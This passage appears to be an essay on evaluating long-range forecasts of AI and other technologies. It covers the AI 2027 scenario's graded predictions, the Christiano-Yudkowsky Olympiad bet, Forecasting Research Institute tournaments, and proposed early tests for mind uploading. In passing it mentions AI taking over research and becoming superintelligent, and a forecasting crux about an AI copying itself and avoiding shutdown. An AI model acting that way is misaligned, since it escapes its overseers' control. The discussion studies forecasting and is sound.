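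A distant date makes a bold prediction even less risky for the speaker, because a mistake harms the speaker's reputation only if somebody remembers the prediction and the speaker still has a reputation to lose. Suppose that each year there is a 7 per cent chance that one of these conditions stops being true. The speaker then has an 80 per cent chance of having to answer for a failed three-year forecast, but only an 11 per cent chance for a thirty-year one. Sceptics who say "never" risk even less, because no date will come when they have to explain themselves.

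Forecasters may have an incentive to pick dates that won't embarrass them, but people do not always follow incentives. If forecasters followed this one, older people could safely name nearer dates, but AI Impacts found practically no relation between age and predicted wait. Several prominent forecasters have also named years when they can expect to be alive and could be blamed for being wrong. The incentive probably affects whose forecasts the public hears more than which dates people believe.

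### When past failures count against a new claim

When people can't check a claim, they often judge it by the record of whoever is making it. Arguing about the claim itself may not resolve the disagreement. In the Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 tournament, neither side of the debate on AI risk persuaded the other. Failed promises can therefore harm people who had no part in making them. *A Sociology of Expectations* points out that disappointed hopes have sometimes severely damaged the credibility of whole professions and industries.

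AI researchers usually cite the "AI winters", periods in the 1970s and 1980s when interest and funding fell, as their example. *Strategic Polysemy in AI Discourse* links them to earlier hype, but *NLP Meets the World* (2025) reports that the computer scientist James Hendler attributed the 1980s winter to a combination of three conditions. One was that the US government had cut research funding in the previous decade. Hendler also thought that researchers had "disowned" expert systems, programs that applied specialists' rules and were doing well in industry, in favour of topics where they had made less progress. Broken promises may have contributed to that winter, but Hendler's explanation suggests that a field can also lose support by neglecting its successful work.

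Past failures are a good reason to discount a new prediction if the same person makes it using the same method and the same sort of evidence. If Musk names another launch window for Mars without any new sign that the rocket will be ready, listeners can reasonably expect another delay. But even the worst record only makes a forecaster uninformative. If a smoke alarm goes off at random, hearing it doesn't change the chance that there is a fire. People who dismiss a warning because earlier ones failed often also conclude that the danger is small, but they would need other evidence to know that.

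A record of failed predictions is weakest as evidence when the technology is changing quickly. In 1958 Simon and his colleague Allen Newell predicted that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years. They were wrong by 29 years. When Garry Kasparov beat Deep Blue in February 1996, a sceptic could have pointed to nearly three decades of failure since the missed deadline, but Kasparov lost to an improved version in May 1997. The programs' playing strength had been rising for decades, and that was much better evidence than the failure of old predictions.

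AI as a whole is now in a similar position. In February 2019 OpenAI held back the full version of its language model GPT-2, fearing people would use it to produce misleading text. It released the full version that November, after finding no strong evidence of misuse. Critics still cite this as a false alarm, and it is fair evidence that the company was too nervous about that model. But GPT-2 struggled to stay on topic for a page, so its harmlessness is weak evidence about the risks of today's models.

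Rapid progress doesn't excuse every failed forecast, though. Someone who has predicted mass unemployment within a year, every year since 2023, has been wrong even though AI was improving quickly, and that counts against the theory behind the prediction. Readers can judge the theory by comparing what the forecaster expected machines of a given ability to do with what such machines did.

Counting failed predictions of human extinction is especially unhelpful, because nobody would be left to count one that came true. The record of warnings about smaller disasters is more informative.

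### The case for speculating early

Price (2024) argues in *Big bang, low bar* that unlikely disasters deserve attention. The worse a possible failure, the less probable it has to be before people can safely ignore it, so those who dismiss a catastrophic risk carry a heavier burden of proof than those who want to investigate it. Price thinks *Nature*'s editors were reckless to call warnings from leading AI scientists fearmongering, because the editors can't have had the expertise to be sure. He suggests commercial aviation as a rough standard, with about one serious accident in 10 million flights.

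His main example is the Space Shuttle *Challenger*, which exploded in January 1986 after engineers had warned that cold weather could make its rubber seals fail. Managers at NASA, the US space agency, said they aimed for one catastrophic failure in 100,000 launches. The engineers the physicist Richard Feynman asked during the investigation put the risk at about one in 100. NASA redesigned the seals and flew 110 more missions, but still lost a second shuttle, *Columbia*, in 2003. One loss in 110 flights is more than 300 times as likely under the engineers' figure as under the managers'.

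People could use Price's principle to block anything by imagining a big enough disaster. Price accepts this objection but thinks it doesn't apply to AI, because the probabilities that experts give are far from tiny. In a survey that Hoes and Gilardi cite, the median machine-learning researcher gave human-level AI a 5 per cent chance of leading to an outcome such as extinction. That figure is a long-range forecast that nobody has tested, whereas the shuttle engineers were worried about something they had built and flown. The AI estimates are enough to justify looking into the risk, but they are a much weaker basis for choosing a particular remedy, especially since delaying a useful technology also has drawbacks.

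Price also asks why people should have to choose between present and future risks. He quotes Stephen Cave and Seán ÓhÉigeartaigh, who argue that decisions made now may heavily constrain later ones. For instance, rules about who may inspect an AI model could help with both biased hiring software and dangerous future systems.

Early research is most valuable when the remedy takes longer to prepare than the danger takes to arrive. In 1994 the mathematician Peter Shor proved that a large quantum computer could break the encryption that protects most internet traffic. Nobody had such a computer, but cryptographers began looking for replacements for that encryption. The US standards agency published the first approved ones in 2024, when quantum computers were still too small to break the old methods. The early start was justified because researchers needed years to try to break the new methods,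 and organisations will need years more to install them. Shor's proof also gave researchers a precise threat to work against, which speculation about superintelligence seldom does.

AI has a less clear-cut example. In 2017 researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind published a way to train a system on people's judgements of its behaviour when nobody can write down exactly what it should do. Several of them were worried about the long-term dangers of AI. Five years later OpenAI used a version of the method to make ChatGPT helpful and polite. Successes like these are easy to pick out afterwards, and nobody has counted the early research that came to nothing. Some critics also say the method made chatbots good enough to sell, which sped up the race its inventors were worried about.

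## Ways to test a long-range claim early

Preparing early for a danger is easier to justify if people can tell, well before the final date, which long-range claims deserve that preparation. *Forecasting AI Progress* (Gruetzemacher, Dorner and colleagues, 2020) reports that 12 experts rated possible research questions, and that how to check forecasts that are still partly unresolved was among the highest priorities. People have since tried several ways of checking AI forecasts early.

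### Milestones and the AI 2027 scenario

Someone who predicts human-level AI in ten years should be able to say what they expect in one year and in three. If those events don't happen, there is reason to doubt the theory behind the prediction long before the ten years are up. If they do happen, they support the theory only to the extent that they were less likely under rival theories.

Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025), in *AI 2027*, wrote down such expectations in unusual detail. Their scenario follows AI from mid-2025 until it takes over AI research in 2027 and soon becomes superintelligent. (They considered 2027 the most likely single year, but three of them had median dates between 2028 and 2031.) They planned to wait, compare the scenario with events, and adjust their forecasts to match the pace of real progress. In February 2026 Lifland and Kokotajlo graded the predictions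 for 2025 and published the results in a spreadsheet. These are some of them:

| Prediction for 2025 | What happened |
|---|---|
| AI scores 85% on SWE-bench Verified, a programming test, by the middle of the year | 74.5% |
| The leading company has yearly revenue of $18 billion | About $20 billion |
| The leading company is worth $500 billion in June | OpenAI was worth that in October |
| The leading company is 3 to 9 months ahead of its rivals | 0 to 2 months |

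The overall figure, 65 per cent of the predicted pace, depends on the averaging method. The mean of the 15 individual predictions was 75 per cent and the median 84 per cent, but seven of the 15 concerned computing power, so the overall figure is an average of category results instead. If progress continued at 65 per cent of the predicted pace, the step from fully automated programming to superintelligence would happen between late 2027 and mid-2029.

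In August Lifland and colleagues raised the figure to between 70 and 90 per cent, but they had changed what they counted. They dropped the test scores for mid-2025, including the programming test, on which AI had made only a fifth of the predicted gain. They also dropped some predictions about computing power that had been mostly on schedule, so the net effect is unclear. Their prediction about public attention to AI was the furthest off, and they wondered whether they had picked the wrong survey to measure it. They also saw no sign of China's government merging the country's AI projects, which happens by mid-2026 in the scenario.

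An average can also hide the most important prediction. The end of the scenario depends heavily on how much AI speeds up AI research, and in February that speed-up was well behind schedule. One of the graders explained on Second Thoughts that the score was so low mainly because they had revised their estimate of how much AI was helping at the start. In November, Lifland and colleagues calculated from METR's estimate that the speed-up was five months ahead of the scenario. Some of this change is real progress, but the speed-up is hard to measure. In METR's randomised trial of AI tools from early 2025, programmers took longer with the tools than without them. Anthropic's technical staff, asked later for their impressions, typically said that AI doubled their coding speed.

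Even a well-measured milestone can't show which of two theories is right if both predict it. In the same month as *AI 2027*, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor published a rival account, *AI as Normal Technology*, which expects AI to change society gradually, as electricity did. That July, people from both sides spent two days at a workshop looking for near-term predictions they strongly disagreed on. Asterisk's *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology* (2025), which the two sides wrote together, reports that they found none. Both sides thought AI might outscore the best humans on most existing tests by 2027 or 2028, yet still be unable to book a flight reliably at the end of 2029.

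Both sides also expected that AI would not yet be discovering new science independently in early 2029. If mathematics counts as science, this already looks wrong, because an OpenAI model disproved Erdős's conjecture in May 2026. But this doesn't help anyone choose between the two sides, because both made the same prediction.

Narayanan and Kapoor write in their newsletter, AI as Normal Technology, that a breakthrough tomorrow should not make anyone more sceptical of their view, because they expect slow effects on society even if AI improves quickly. Reaching most of the milestones in *AI 2027* would therefore not count against their view, but the view is still testable. They predict that AI will not do meaningfully better than trained teams of people at forecasting events such as elections. They also accept that their view will have failed, or stopped being useful, if within a decade people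 are using AI that matches top humans at virtually everything. They add that Kokotajlo's 2021 forecasts for 2026 were "eerily accurate" about the technology but generally wrong about its social effects, so a forecaster who is right about one kind of milestone may be wrong about another.

### The Olympiad bet

Two people can bet against each other when they assign different probabilities to the same event. In *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer*, the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano (2022) set out the terms of a bet with Eliezer Yudkowsky on the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for the world's best school students. Yudkowsky would win if, in any year from 2022 to 2025, an AI built before the contest could earn a gold medal within the usual time limits. Christiano gave this a chance of at most 8 per cent, and Yudkowsky at least 16 per cent.

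Christiano and Yudkowsky staked reputation instead of money. Christiano would concede "1 bit of epistemic credit" if he lost and earn an eighth of a bit if he won. These amounts come from the likelihood ratios. Yudkowsky gave a gold medal a probability of 0.16 and Christiano gave it 0.08, so a gold medal favours Yudkowsky by 2 to 1, which is one bit. A result without a gold medal would have favoured Christiano by only 0.92 / 0.84, or about 1.1 to 1, which is roughly an eighth of a bit.

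Christiano later posted a more precise rule on a prediction market, *Will an AI get gold on any International Math Olympiad by the end of 2025?* He would concede after a credible public announcement that an AI built before 15 July 2025 had fully solved enough of that year's problems for gold. OpenAI and Google both announced such results that month, and the market settled in Yudkowsky's favour with Christiano's agreement.

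A reader who had trusted the two men equally could now give Yudkowsky's view a 67 per cent chance of being right. Christiano thought a much smaller change would also be reasonable, since neither had considered the question carefully. Yudkowsky won, but he too had thought a gold medal unlikely.

The two men disagree more broadly about whether AI will transform the world gradually or suddenly. Christiano wrote in advance that losing the bet might raise his probability of a sudden takeoff from 30 to 50 per cent, and of transformative AI by 2040 from 25 to about 40 per cent. But he also explained that the bet was a poor test of their dispute, because he expects steady progress in fields where many people are working, and few had been working on machine proofs. The two had looked for a question closer to the dispute but couldn't agree on one. After the result, one reader admitted to having lost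 track of what the underlying disagreement was.

A bet on economic growth would have been more relevant. In the discussion under *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer*, Christiano put the chance of four consecutive years of growth above 10 per cent before 2045 at 25 per cent. Yudkowsky thought a long boom before the end of the world was less likely. But Yudkowsky could hardly win such a bet before 2045 unless the world was visibly about to end, when the winnings would be of little use to him.

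### Why money works badly

Distant bets are poor investments even for people who are sure they are right. Suppose two people each stake $100 on an even bet that settles in thirty years. The winner collects $200, but $100 invested at 5 per cent a year would have grown to $432. They could invest the stakes in the meantime, but they would still need to live long enough to collect. Tying up money can be a problem over shorter periods too. One reader of Christiano's post thought the market's price for the Olympiad was badly wrong but complained that betting would lock up their play money for years.

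Nobody could collect a bet on human extinction after it happened, so the person who predicts it has to be paid in advance. In 2017 the economist Bryan Caplan paid Yudkowsky $100, and Yudkowsky agreed to pay back $200, adjusted for inflation, if AI had not ended the world by 2030. The bet is equivalent to a loan at about 5.5 per cent a year above inflation. An optimist might accept such a loan if he needed cash, and a pessimist might refuse it if he could borrow at a lower rate, so the terms reveal little about what either man believes. Greg Colbourn, who took the pessimistic side of the bet described in *I bet Greg Colbourn 10 k€ that AI will not kill us*, valued it partly as a way to show how serious he was.

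Bets work better when the event is fairly near and both sides expect to survive it. In *Bet on Explosive AI-Driven Growth* (2026), three people, including the philosopher William MacAskill, staked $60,000 against $240,000 from the economist Benjamin Moll and one other person. MacAskill's side wins if US output per person grows by at least 15 per cent within a single year by the end of 2033. Growth is measured from the previous peak, so a rebound from a recession would not be enough. At these odds, MacAskill's side is worth taking for anyone who thinks the chance of such growth is above 20 per cent. However, slower growth would not show that AI had failed to reach human level, because regulation or a shortage of factories could delay its economic effects.

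### The 2022 tournament

In a tournament, many people answer the same questions, so researchers can check whether good short-range forecasters hold different long-range views than other participants. The Forecasting Research Institute tried this in 2022 with 80 superforecasters and 89 experts on dangers such as AI, nuclear war and pandemics. *Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* reports that the institute encouraged participants to forecast accurately and to give reasons that improved other people's forecasts.

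The experts were more worried than the superforecasters, especially about AI. The median AI expert gave a 3 per cent chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, and the median superforecaster gave 0.38 per cent. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) report in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that neither side had materially changed the other's views after four months of discussion. They suspect that people look for evidence that confirms their views when results are unlikely to embarrass them. The participants most worried about AI made extreme forecasts for distant dates but not for near ones, which fits this explanation but also fits an honest belief that AI becomes dangerous only once it is much more capable.

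By 2025, 38 of the 172 questions had answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* (2025) gives the probabilities that each group had assigned to what AI then achieved:

| Achievement | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH (competition problems) | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score reached on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 25% | 7.2% |
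| Score reached on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold at the Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |

Both groups underestimated AI progress, and the superforecasters underestimated it more. If the four results were independent, they would favour the experts by about 65 to 1. But they are far from independent, because all four depended on how fast language models improved, so the true ratio could be as low as 3 or 4 to 1.

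The experts did worse on green technology. They expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $3.50 a kilogram in 2024, and the superforecasters expected $4.50, but it cost $7.50. Perhaps experts tend to expect more change in their own field than outsiders do, which made their forecasts more accurate for AI but less accurate for hydrogen. Across all the questions, the two groups were about equally accurate. Individuals in both groups were typically no more accurate than two simple rules, one assuming that nothing would change and the other that existing trends would continue.

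People whose short-range forecasts were more accurate did not hold noticeably different views about the long run. The Forecasting Research Institute compared participants' accuracy with their estimates of various risks by 2100, and every correlation was close to zero. Short-range scores therefore gave little help in identifying the most trustworthy long-range forecasters. The result is not conclusive, because many of the 38 short-range questions concerned unlikely events that did not happen. Such questions do little to separate skill from luck, which would hide any real connection.

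More questions will be answered in 2030, including whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that AGI exists. Experts gave this a 9 per cent chance and superforecasters 1 per cent. If he has, the likelihood ratio will favour the experts by 9 to 1, and if he has not, it will favour the superforecasters by less than 1.1 to 1.

### Opponents who look for a test together

In an adversarial collaboration, people who disagree design the test together. The Forecasting Research Institute tried this in April and May 2023 with 11 people worried about AI and 11 sceptics, most of them superforecasters. For eight weeks they read, argued and looked for *cruxes*, questions whose answers by 2030 would most change their estimates of the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2100. The typical sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the typical worried participant spent 31.

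The worried group's median estimate fell from 25 to 20 per cent, and the sceptics' rose from 0.10 to 0.12 per cent. Little of this small change came from the discussion. Of the six worried participants who lowered their estimates, three said they did so because policymakers and the public had started paying attention to AI risk. Both groups could summarise the other's arguments well, so misunderstanding does not seem to explain why they still disagreed.

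One of the best cruxes was whether METR or a similar group would find by 2030 that an AI could, for example, copy itself and avoid being shut down. Sceptics would become more worried if it could, and the others would become less worried if it could not. The participants' own figures implied that learning the answer would reduce a typical disagreement from 22.7 percentage points to 21.5, or by about 5 per cent, averaged over both possible answers.

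Both groups already gave about a 90 per cent chance that AI would outperform people in over 95 per cent of economically relevant fields by 2100, so progress in AI's general abilities was not a strong crux. They disagreed about what would happen afterwards. The worried group's median date for AI replacing humans as the main force shaping the future was 2045, and the sceptics' was 2450. The rapid progress since 2023 may therefore have done less to settle their argument than either group's supporters think.

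Cruxes like these could go into the Lakatosian scorecards that Tetlock and colleagues propose. Both sides would state their probabilities before the event, and these would determine how much each should change its view afterwards. Christiano's post about the Olympiad is close to an entry in such a scorecard, since it gives the event, both men's probabilities and the changes he expected to make. A complete entry might also record whether he made them and, if not, his reason and any new prediction that followed from it.

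Narayanan and Kapoor could add their own entry by giving a probability that AI will beat the best human teams at forecasting elections by a certain year, and saying what they would give up if it did. No one could make them keep that promise, but readers could see whether they did.

### Three questions about uploading

"Mind uploading by mid-century" isn't due for another 24 years. To find earlier tests, people first need to agree on what the prediction means. Suppose it comes true if, by 31 December 2050, somebody runs an emulation of a particular person's brain and the person's friends cannot tell its answers from the original's. This definition sets aside whether the person survives. Before that can happen, researchers must map far more brain tissue, work out how mapped neurons behave, and show that scans preserve memories. Each question below tests one of these steps. The thresholds are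 partly judgement calls, and the answer to a question is "no" if nobody has published a suitable result by the deadline.

> By 31 December 2031, will a research group publish a map of at least 10 per cent of one mouse's brain, detailed enough to show the synapses?

The largest such maps of mammal brains now cover about one cubic millimetre, and a tenth of a mouse brain is about 50 cubic millimetres. To map that much in five years, researchers would have to double the mapped volume about every 11 months. At that rate, they would finish a human brain in about 2045. Meeting the five-year target would therefore show that mapping was on schedule for mid-century, but not that anyone could turn a map into a working emulation. Missing it would make uploading by 2050 less likely but wouldn't rule it out, because mapping could still speed up later if funding or AI tools improved.

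> By 31 December 2029, will a computer model of the worm *C. elegans* predict the activity of at least 150 neurons in living worms as accurately as one worm's activity predicts another's? The modellers must not have seen data from the test worms, and each test worm must have a disabled neuron that worked in every worm used to build the model.

Disabling a neuron helps distinguish a true emulation, which should respond much as the damaged worm does, from a program that has only learned what healthy worms usually do, which will probably fail. A "yes" would show that researchers can emulate at least one very small nervous system. It would be little evidence of when they could emulate a human brain, which has nearly 300 million times as many neurons. A "no" could mean that the problem is very hard or that too few people have worked on it, so anyone using this question should also record how many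 serious attempts there were.

> By 31 December 2031, will researchers train each of ten fruit flies to avoid one of two smells, scan the flies' brains, and, for at least nine of them, identify from the scan alone which smell it was trained to avoid?

Someone guessing at random would succeed about once in a hundred attempts. A "yes" would be good evidence that a scan can preserve a simple memory in readable form, which would support the roadmap's assumption that an emulation can leave out some of the brain's detail. It would not show that human memories of childhood are equally readable. A "no" will be almost useless as evidence if nobody tries the experiment, but if several teams try it with excellent scans and fail, that will count against uploading by 2050 and against the idea that current scanning methods capture enough detail.

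The answers are useful only if people who believe in uploading by 2050 and people who doubt it both give their probabilities now, and those probabilities must differ. If both groups give the mouse brain map a 40 per cent chance, for example, they will learn something about mapping mouse brains but not which group is right about uploading.

Some people who expect uploading by 2050 may think AI will do most of the necessary research after 2031. They could predict three "no" answers without changing their forecast, so these questions would not test their view. They should say so in advance and name something they expect AI to do for neuroscience sooner, such as cutting the cost of mapping a whole mouse brain to under $100 million by 2031.
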